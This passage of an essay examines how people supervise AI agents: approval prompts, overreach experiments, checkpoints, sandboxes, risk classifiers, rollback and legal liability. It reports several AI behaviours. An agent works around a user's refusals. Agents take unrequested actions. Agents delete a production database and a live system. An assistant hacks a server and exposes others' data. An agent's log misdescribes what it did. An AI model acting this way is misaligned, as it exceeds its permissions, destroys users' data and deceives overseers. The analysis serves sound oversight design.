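|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18 | 40% |
| AI model handles some actions | 44 | 10 | 46% |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 60% |

In Yan's experiment, people who were asked to approve each action allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreach, so they could partly tell the two apart. They stopped overreach far more often than Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. Yan's participants saw few prompts, overreach was common, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. Any of these could have helped, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to show which did.

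The participants who wrote their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to answer prompts for most decisions, and they approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. Salerno and colleagues summarize the experiment as showing that people approved most of the overreach, but only this group did.

The approval rate in this group may be high partly because people who chose "never" for a category got no requests in it, so the more permissive participants answered them. But this selection effect can't explain the 60% in the table, which counts all overreach, including actions the rules blocked automatically. Participants in this group may have felt that writing rules had already protected them, though Yan's data can't confirm this. Their sense of control was high, as it was in the other groups.

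Participants also approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulation, they said how they would want an agent to handle various actions. In 56 cases, a participant who wrote an "ask" rule was later asked to approve an overreaching action they had said the agent should never take. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

Rules still have some value, because "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without anyone having to pay attention. In the private-information category, "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones, but only ten of the 35 people chose it. People couldn't have known this in advance, and in the other three categories "never" would also have blocked useful work.

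Overreach in this experiment meant any action outside the assigned tasks, harmful or not. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers might welcome. Excluding that call, the group approved 32% of the overreach. No participant's real money or messages were at risk. Yan recruited some participants later for the rules group alone, which weakened the random assignment, but the result was similar without them.

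### When a refusal doesn't stop the agent

Correctly refusing a request may not prevent the outcome the user wanted to avoid. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals.

When a user denies a request, an agent that looks for another way to finish the task is often doing what the user wants, for example when it can do the job without a sensitive file. But a prompt that offers only "allow" or "deny" doesn't let the user specify whether they object to the method or to its purpose. A user who denies access to a password file may mean only that the agent should leave that file alone, or that it should not do anything that requires the password.

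## Checkpoints, undo and limits on actions that cannot be reversed

A user who has to approve every action gives the same few seconds to archiving a newsletter as to paying an invoice. It makes more sense for the agent to ask for approval only when an error would be serious and permanent.

Suppose an agent clearing an inbox moves 95 messages and sends five replies, and each action has a 2% chance of being wrong. The user can undo a wrong move for $1, but a wrong reply costs $100. Checking an action takes 50 cents' worth of time and catches 80% of errors. On average, checking the five replies saves $8 and costs $2.50, while checking the 95 moves saves $1.52 and costs $47.50. These figures assume the user notices the wrong moves while they are still cheap to fix.

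In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. When asked what would persuade them to grant agents more autonomy, 19% of those who gave a usable answer mentioned ways to limit or undo mistakes, compared with 66% who mentioned reliability.

### Degrees of reversibility

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, sort an agent's actions into three groups. A user can undo a reversible action completely, for example by clearing a draft. A compensatable action has lasting effects that a further action can counteract, as when a cancellation follows a mistaken announcement. After an irreversible action, nothing restores what was there before. In practice, the three groups amount to instant undo, costly repair and no repair, and one action can involve all three:

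| Action | Instant undo | Costly repair | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Only while the mail service holds it back | A correction or apology | The recipient has read it |
| Deleting a file that has a backup | While it is still in the trash | Restoring the backup | Changes since the last backup |
| Making a payment | While it is pending | A refund request or dispute | The money, if the recipient refuses or disappears |
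| Leaking a secret | None | Replacing a password or key | Whatever a stranger has already copied |

How easily an action can be reversed depends on its timing and scale as well as on the type of action. Canceling a meeting is easy a minute after the agent schedules it, but no longer easy once a colleague has booked a flight to attend. A user can return one message to the inbox with a click, but sorting out 10,000 misfiled messages could take days.

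### Regret without an error

People may want a say over irreversible steps even when the agent does them well. In the OpenClaw study by Pochampally and colleagues, students trusted the agent least with the email task (3.10 out of 5) and most wanted it to ask first (4.65, compared with averages of 2.40 to 2.85 for the other four tasks). Eighteen of the 20 students wanted a preview of the email, which is consistent with the delegation regret described earlier. A milder form of that regret appeared when the agent saved a schedule as a file without mentioning it, which surprised eight students.

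The researchers suggest that irreversibility and visibility to others mattered more than high stakes. The task with the highest stakes, identifying which version of an assignment to submit, scored 3.80 for trust and only 2.40 for wanting approval. But in that task the agent only recommended a file, and the student made the final decision. The email task also involved another person, and students rated the agent's success lowest on it, at 3.70 compared with 4.30 to 4.80 on the other tasks, so some of the distrust may have been about quality. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order. The study shows that these students wanted to approve an email before it was sent, but it doesn't show that irreversibility was the reason.

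Nor did it test whether a preview would have prevented the regret. Evidence for the main designs varies a good deal:

| Design | What it limits | Main cost | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan preview | Misunderstandings before work starts | Reading time | Experiment with mixed results |
| Mid-task confirmation | Errors that spread to later steps | Interruptions | Experiment with a simulated agent |
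| Sandbox | Damage outside a set area | Setup and blocked work | A company's usage figures |
| Automatic risk classifier | Actions that look dangerous | Missed dangers and false alarms | A company's comparison with human testers |
| Saved states and rollback | Lasting damage | Slower work and lost newer changes | Experiment with a replayed agent |
| Delayed deletion | Permanent loss of data | Storage, and data that lingers | In use, with little direct evidence |
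| Spending cap | The size of a financial loss | Blocked purchases | Little direct evidence |
| Autonomy earned task by task | Too much freedom too early | Record-keeping | Mostly proposals |
| Cognitive forcing | Hasty acceptance | Effort and lower satisfaction | Experiment with AI advice, not agents |

### Previews and mid-task checks

A plan preview lists the agent's intended steps before it starts, when the user may need only a sentence to correct a misunderstanding. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, however, most people accepted flawed plans, and some made a good plan worse by editing it. A preview of the action itself, such as the finished email or the list of files to be deleted, comes later and is more exact. Pochampally's and Wu's groups recommend such previews, but neither tested them.

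Mid-task confirmation stops the agent at selected points so the user can check the work so far. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When a result looked wrong, participants usually went back through the history from the beginning, found the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the later steps. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

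The researchers then built a model to calculate when to check the agent's work. It uses the agent's chance of getting each step right and the time needed to check the work, diagnose errors and redo steps. The model works backwards from the last step and finds, for each point, the next checkpoint that minimizes the expected remaining time.

A simpler version shows the tradeoff. Suppose a task has 20 steps of one minute each, a check takes two minutes and catches every error, and the agent then redoes everything since the last check. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, a block of *k* steps takes an average of (*k* + 2)/*pᵏ* minutes, including repeats. For the whole task, the averages are:

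| Check after every | Total time, *p* = 95% | Part spent checking, *p* = 95% | Total time, *p* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 63 minutes | 42 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 2 steps | 44 minutes | 22 minutes | 41 minutes |
| 5 steps | 36 minutes | 10 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 10 steps | 40 minutes | 7 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 20 steps | 61 minutes | 6 minutes | 27 minutes |

With the 95% agent, checking every five steps is much faster than checking every step or only at the end, but with the 99% agent, mid-task checks save almost no time. These comparisons only apply to steps the agent can redo. If step 12 sends an email, the user needs to check before step 12, whatever schedule is fastest.

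Zhou and colleagues tested their model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Thirty-nine of them (81%) preferred the mid-task checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took about 14% less time with the mid-task checks. The researchers had set the agents' errors in advance, so the time saved would probably be smaller with an agent that rarely makes mistakes.

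The model also assumes that a check reveals any error, but people failed to identify an error in five of the 40 trials with commercial agents. A common problem was that an agent's log didn't match what it had done. In one case, the log recorded a click on 4 July, but the screen showed 9 July. A checkpoint should therefore show the user the actual state of the work, not only the agent's description of it.

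### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a closed-off area in which an agent can work freely. In Claude Code's version, the operating system stops commands from changing files outside the project folder or connecting to unapproved websites. Both limits are necessary, because an agent with unrestricted internet access could send out the user's login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox.

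Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. The same cut would leave the user in the earlier example with 64 requests a week instead of 400, and reading them carefully would take 16 minutes instead of 100. The figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

Anthropic calls sandboxes "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability. It also warns in its documentation that an agent with any network access can still leak data it can read, and that the built-in sandbox restricts commands but not Claude Code's own file-editing tools. A sandbox cannot make actions outside it reversible. An agent can practice deleting mail on a copy of an inbox, but it has to leave the sandbox to send a real message.

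### Letting another AI decide

Claude Code's auto mode uses an automatic risk classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs and blocks those that look dangerous. It has more than 20 default rules, which cover actions such as destroying data, sending data outside the project, weakening security and bypassing review.

The classifier works in two stages. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarized Anthropic's figures, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. But in 1,000 artificial examples of attempts to leak data, the share missed rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. The full system also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

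If 100 of 10,000 actions were harmful, a classifier with those rates would stop 83 of them, let the other 17 run without human review, and wrongly block about 40 harmless actions.

That may still be better than relying on a tired user. The website Hyrax reports that in the experiment where Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and did equally well late in a session. Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The earlier doubts about that experiment apply to this comparison too. A classifier also can't account for every user's wishes, so it may catch a command that wipes a disk but miss an email the user would have wanted to reword.

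The gain also depends on how much more work people then delegate. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. In the experiment, the classifier let through about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did. If an agent attempted eight times as many dangerous commands, the classifier would let through about as many as the testers did.

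### Undoing the damage

Rollback lets a user return to an earlier saved version of the work. Yang and colleagues built TaskVM, an interface in which users specify what should change and what must stay the same. A separate AI checks the screen against those instructions. A rollback preview marks the effects that the system can't reverse.

Thirty-seven people used both TaskVM and a chat interface to supervise recorded agent runs. On seven-point scales, they rated their trust at 5.54 with TaskVM and 4.36 with chat, and their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat. Eleven people rolled back work with TaskVM, and two did with chat. But when a run required them to step in, they did so correctly in 12 of 35 scored attempts with each interface, so they felt more in control with TaskVM without intervening more successfully. Yang and colleagues interpret the equal results as a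 sign that neither interface offered easier opportunities to intervene.

Rollback is hard to make reliable. In automated tests, TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of six attempts, and it took about 2.2 times as long as a simpler agent on the tasks. Restoring an earlier version can also erase later changes worth keeping. For example, rolling a calendar back to noon deletes an appointment that a colleague added at one o'clock.

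Delayed deletion keeps data recoverable for a while after someone deletes it. Railway added a 48-hour window after the PocketOS incident, which is long enough to recover data if the loss is discovered the next morning, as it was in that case. But if an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the window has closed. Delayed deletion also uses storage and keeps private data that the user may have wanted gone at once. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay, or one mistaken command could delete the data permanently.

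### Caps and earned autonomy

A spending cap limits losses that may be impossible to reverse. With limits of $50 per purchase and $200 per month, an agent can't waste more than $200 in a month. It can still make poor purchases below the limits, such as the unrequested $25 lounge pass in Yan's experiment. With only the per-purchase limit, an agent could split a $500 order into ten $50 purchases. A low cap could also stop the agent from buying an urgent train ticket.

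Users can also give an agent more freedom one kind of task at a time. A user might first let an email agent only make suggestions, then let it archive newsletters, and later let it file receipts, while still approving every reply. This requires a running estimate of the agent's reliability, and Zhou and colleagues propose a way to keep one. If earlier tests count as nine successes and one failure, the estimate starts at 90%. Twenty more successes raise it to 29/30, or 97%, and a failure then lowers it to 29/31, or 94%. The method works only if the user checks the results, because errors the user misses count as successes.

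Hedwig, a system proposed by Salerno and colleagues, would instead use developers' decisions and feedback to learn when they want a coding agent to check with them. The risk is that it would also learn from approvals developers gave out of fatigue.

A good record is weak support for letting an agent take high-stakes, irreversible actions without approval. To be 95% confident that an agent makes fewer than one error in 1,000 such actions, a user would need to see about 3,000 in a row without an error. Few people will ever watch an agent make 3,000 large payments, so it is reasonable to keep requiring approval for each one even after years without a problem.

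### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes a person think before accepting an AI's output. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with 199 people who used an AI's advice to choose healthier ingredients for meals. People either made their own choice before seeing the advice, had to wait for it, or saw it only if they asked. With cognitive forcing, they followed wrong advice less often than when they simply received advice with an explanation.

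Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thinking, so these designs may do less for those who most need them.

An agent could use the same idea by asking the user to type the amount of a payment, or to say how many messages it should send before it shows that it has selected 212. This extrapolates from the experiment, which tested single pieces of advice and did not involve payments or messages. The method would be worse than ordinary prompts if applied to every action, but it would suit the few steps where a mistake would be serious and permanent.

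### How safeguards can backfire

Users may turn off a safeguard that annoys them. Claude Code, for example, lets users who are tired of approving actions turn off all permission prompts, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Suppose a strict design catches 90% of harmful actions but half of users switch it off, while a milder one catches 60% and everyone keeps it on. If the users who switch off the strict design face the same risks as those who keep it, it catches 45% of harmful actions overall, compared with 60% for the milder one. This supports interrupting users rarely, but still checking with them before a large payment.

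Undo may also make people careless. In the earlier inbox example, even an unreliable agent was worth using because its mistakes were easy to fix, so some relaxation is sensible. It becomes harmful when people are just as relaxed about actions they can't undo. In the TaskVM experiment, trust rose but the success of people's interventions did not, which is some reason for concern, though the experiment didn't test whether people checked less because they could roll back. Labels that mark irreversible steps might help if people read them.

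Some harm comes to light only after the chance to undo it has gone. The table shows the share of errors that someone would notice in time, assuming that the chance of noticing one is the same each day:

| Average time until someone notices | 48-hour window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 week | 25% | 99% |
| 6 months | 1% | 15% |

A longer undo window helps a great deal with errors that people find within weeks, such as a missing folder. It helps little with a contract that nobody opens until the following spring, and it can't undo the exposure of a customer list that a stranger has already copied.

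## Whether over-delegation is the user's fault

When nobody can undo an agent's mistake, someone has to bear the loss. The case for blaming the user has four premises:

1. The user chose to delegate the task.
2. The user knew the agent could fail, because the provider had warned them.
3. The user granted the access that made the damage possible.
4. A person who freely takes a known risk is responsible for what follows.

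Blaming the user fits some cases well. Someone who gives an agent full control of a business account, turns off every confirmation prompt to save time and keeps no backups has taken a risk they could have reduced with an afternoon's work. Holding users responsible in such cases also gives them a reason to be careful. If providers paid for every loss, users would have less reason to check, and careful users would help pay for careless ones through higher prices.

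The rival diagnosis is abuse, Parasuraman and Riley's term for when designers or managers automate a job without due regard for the people who must supervise it. They argued that abuse can lead to misuse, so both diagnoses can apply to one incident. How much weight each deserves depends on how far the first three premises hold.

### Delegating under a mandate

Some people use agents because their employer expects it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro, the company's coding agent, and closely tracked adoption. Amazon also reportedly advised staff to use Kiro instead of outside products such as Claude Code, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*.

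A weekly target doesn't force anyone to give an agent a risky task or stop watching it, so an engineer at Amazon still had choices. An employer removes more of that choice by setting a workload that leaves no time for review. If an employee must deliver ten agent-written changes a day and each needs 40 minutes of careful reading, reading them takes 6 hours 40 minutes. An employee who skims them is over-delegating, but the manager who set the target made that almost unavoidable. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers drop output targets that discourage scrutiny and assign oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work.

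### What the terms tell users

Providers use their terms of service to warn users and assign responsibility. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) have a section on "dots", the company's autonomous agents, and related features. It makes users "responsible for actions they [the agents] take and content they share on your behalf", and for any payments an agent makes for them. Users must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which tracks changes to such terms, dates these duties to 30 September 2026.

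Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individuals' use of Claude, make the user responsible for "all Actions" and warn that actions may not "operate as you intended". As far as the law allows, Anthropic limits its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous six months. A subscriber who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120.

Where courts enforce them, these clauses determine whether the user or the provider bears a loss. They don't establish that the user could have foreseen or prevented it. OpenAI's standard is sensible because it ties supervision to the stakes, but a user also needs to know how often the agent fails. Anthropic goes further and tells users not to rely on any action without independently confirming its accuracy. A user who did this for every newsletter would, like Ben in the earlier example, spend more on checks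 than the checks saved. Confirmation also comes too late for an email the agent has already sent.

Neither company's terms give failure rates. A European medicine leaflet normally indicates how common each side effect is, but a warning that an agent makes mistakes applies equally to agents that are 97% and 70% reliable. The inbox owner, who needed 92%, couldn't tell from such a warning whether an agent was reliable enough, nor from launch videos that show only successes. Providers can't measure every user's tasks, but they could publish failure rates for common kinds of work, as OpenAI has done for its own agents' research tasks.

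Mitchell and colleagues argue that responsibility for oversight falls "almost entirely on users" while the means to exercise it are "virtually absent". The second claim is too strong for coding agents, which now offer sandboxes, saved states and automatic checks. It is more accurate for users who can't read the code or whose product hides what the agent did.

### Who set the permissions

A user who clicks "allow" has in one sense granted access, but someone else chose the options. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its browser when Michael and Roesner tested it. Some app-building tools published users' apps by default, and a company that chooses a default effectively decides for everyone who never looks at it.

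A test from American negligence law helps divide responsibility for over-delegation. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is at fault for skipping a precaution if the burden of taking it was smaller than the expected loss it would have prevented (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size).

Suppose a hosting company has 10,000 customers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that an agent will delete data worth $30,000. The expected loss is $30 per customer per year. To prevent that loss, a customer would have to spend $120 worth of time each year learning how tokens work and making narrow ones. The company could prevent it for everyone by delaying deletions, for $50,000 a year, or $5 per customer. By Hand's test, the company is at fault for doing nothing and the customer isn't.

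A customer with $500,000 worth of data has an expected loss of $500, so spending $120 is worthwhile for that customer too. If neither acts, both are at fault. Under this test, individuals with little to lose therefore tend to be at fault less often than businesses that hold other people's records.

### The founder and his suppliers

PocketOS, the car rental software company whose database an agent deleted in nine seconds, was a business of this second kind. Its founder, Jer Crane, aimed much of his complaint at the hosting company, Railway. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes him objecting that there was "No confirmation step" and "No environment scoping".

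Several parties could have prevented the loss:

| Party | What it controlled | What could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The files its agent could read, and its own copies of the data | Keeping the token out of reach, or a recent backup elsewhere |
| Cursor and Anthropic | The agent's software and model | Blocking a deletion that nobody had requested |
| Railway | Tokens, deletion commands and stored backups | A token limited to domains, or delayed deletion |

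Any one of these measures might have prevented the loss, so we can't single out one party as its cause. Crane's complaint about token scopes has merit even if Railway did offer narrower tokens, as it maintained. His complaint about confirmation is weaker than it sounds, because an agent can type "DELETE" as easily as a person can. To be effective, the request would have to reach a human through a channel the agent couldn't use.

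PocketOS was also a supplier. The rental companies that lost their bookings had not chosen the agent, read its terms or created the token, so PocketOS was still accountable to them even if Railway was mostly at fault.

Much of the coverage focused on the agent's written "confession". *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that calling an agent "rogue" doesn't explain how it got the power to do harm. Blaming the agent also achieves little, because software can't compensate anyone or redesign a token.

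### "User error" at Amazon

Amazon blamed people for an outage that involved Kiro, its own AI coding tool. In December 2025, engineers at its cloud division let Kiro change a live system. The result was a 13-hour outage, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes a Financial Times report.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected a single cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage and argued that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or with a manual change.

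Gizmodo answered that a person could have made the same error, but didn't. Both points are correct. The risk depended on the permissions, which determined how much a mistake could destroy, and on how often the agent made such mistakes. To find out whether Kiro made matters worse, Amazon would have to compare how often Kiro and human engineers with the same permissions make destructive changes. Its public reply contains no such comparison.

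Even if "user error" is accurate, the user was an Amazon employee working under Amazon's rules. The Decoder reports that the AI tools had operator-level permissions and that Amazon did not require a second person to review their changes at the time. Amazon confirms that it later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Adding this safeguard after the accident doesn't prove that Amazon was negligent not to have it earlier, since risks are easier to see in hindsight, but an individual engineer could not have imposed it on the whole division. If the reported permissions are right, the case has elements of both misuse and abuse.

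A later dispute, at Amazon, followed a similar course. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference was removed before a staff meeting to discuss the incidents. The deletion may have been meant to protect a product or to correct a hasty draft. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user error "have broader impact than it should have". That explanation assigns responsibility to both the user and the systems.

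Crane, a customer, blamed the products, while Amazon, which sells Kiro, blamed the people using it. Both had a reason to prefer their own explanation, so the facts about permissions and review are more useful than either explanation.

### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act comes closest to writing the abuse diagnosis into law. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

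The EU has postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, Article 14 will not apply to most ordinary agent users. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally count as high-risk, but one that clears an inbox or builds a booking app generally would not. The Act's duties for organizations that use AI also don't apply to people using it for personal purposes. Where Article 14 does apply, making overseers aware of automation bias may not help much, since telling people to verify an automated system's output has failed to prevent the bias in experiments. Mitchell and colleagues add that governance frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically do what the rules expect at each decision.

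The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Existing rules mostly treat an agent as its user's instrument. Under a uniform law that nearly every state has adopted, an electronic agent can bind its user to a contract that no human reviewed. A user whose agent bought an unwanted $25 lounge pass would therefore probably have to pay for it. Computer crime laws are harder to apply because they generally require intent or knowledge, and a user may not know that an agent has broken into anything.

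The most important appeals ruling so far concerned an agent that did what its users wanted. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and sued under the main federal anti-hacking law. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted an order against Perplexity. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because the assistant was a tool and not a person, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026).

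That ruling doesn't make users liable for whatever their agents do. The court worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and Ropes & Gray quotes it as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other law, such as tort, and whether a provider with more control over its agent might itself count as gaining access.

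Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a traveler, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts that the airline called the chatbot "a separate legal entity", and that a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. The decision shows that a business can be responsible to its customers for what its software tells them. It doesn't settle how the business and its AI supplier should share the cost, and the chatbot only gave an answer rather than taking an action.

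No published court or regulatory decision appears to have settled who pays when an agent harms its own user, or a stranger, through an action the user neither requested nor wanted. An example connected with a May 2026 discussion paper from Singapore shows the difficulty. An assistant has to book its user into a class at midnight, but the server holding her details is down, so it hacks the server and exposes other people's data. According to The Business Times, the agent's reasoning showed that it would normally have asked her, but she was asleep. A negligence claim requires that someone owed the victims care, fell short of it and caused the loss. It is hard to fault the user for being asleep, and the company that built the model may never have heard of the server's owner.

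Lawmakers may fill part of this gap. On 1 October 2026, US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that could make agent builders and the businesses that run agents liable for hacking by those agents. The bill would do little for someone whose own agent deletes their files without hacking anything. Dickinson Wright also describes two lawsuits against OpenAI, one by a nonprofit and one by Florida's attorney general.

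### The freedom to take a risk

Strong protection can stop people from taking risks they understand and accept. A hobbyist who runs an agent on an old laptop may lose a weekend's work and still consider the experiment worthwhile. Adults are allowed to take far greater risks with themselves, such as climbing mountains and starting businesses. If providers had to pay for every loss like the hobbyist's, they might remove the feature or require approval for each command, and users would have to delegate less than they safely could.

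Defaults can protect people without taking that choice away. Suppose 100 of a product's 1,000 users would each gain $200 a year from giving an agent broad access, and the other 900 would each lose $50 on average. Switching from narrow to broad access takes $10 worth of time. Compared with narrow access for everyone, the results are:

| Policy | Who ends up with broad access | Total gain or loss per year |
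|---|---|---|
| Broad access by default | Everyone | −$25,000 |
| No broad access | Nobody | $0 |
| Narrow default | The 100 who benefit | +$19,000 |
| Narrow default | Those 100 and 300 others | +$1,000 |

A narrow default works best if mainly the users who benefit from changing it do so. If more than 316 of the other users also change it, perhaps because they are tired of interruptions, a ban would work better. The case for letting users decide therefore depends partly on how well they choose, and publishing failure rates would help them choose without restricting anyone.

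The argument also requires that the person who takes the risk bears any loss. The hobbyist meets that condition, but an accountant who gives an agent access to clients' tax records is risking other people's information. An employee who uses an agent to meet a target may not have freely chosen the risk.
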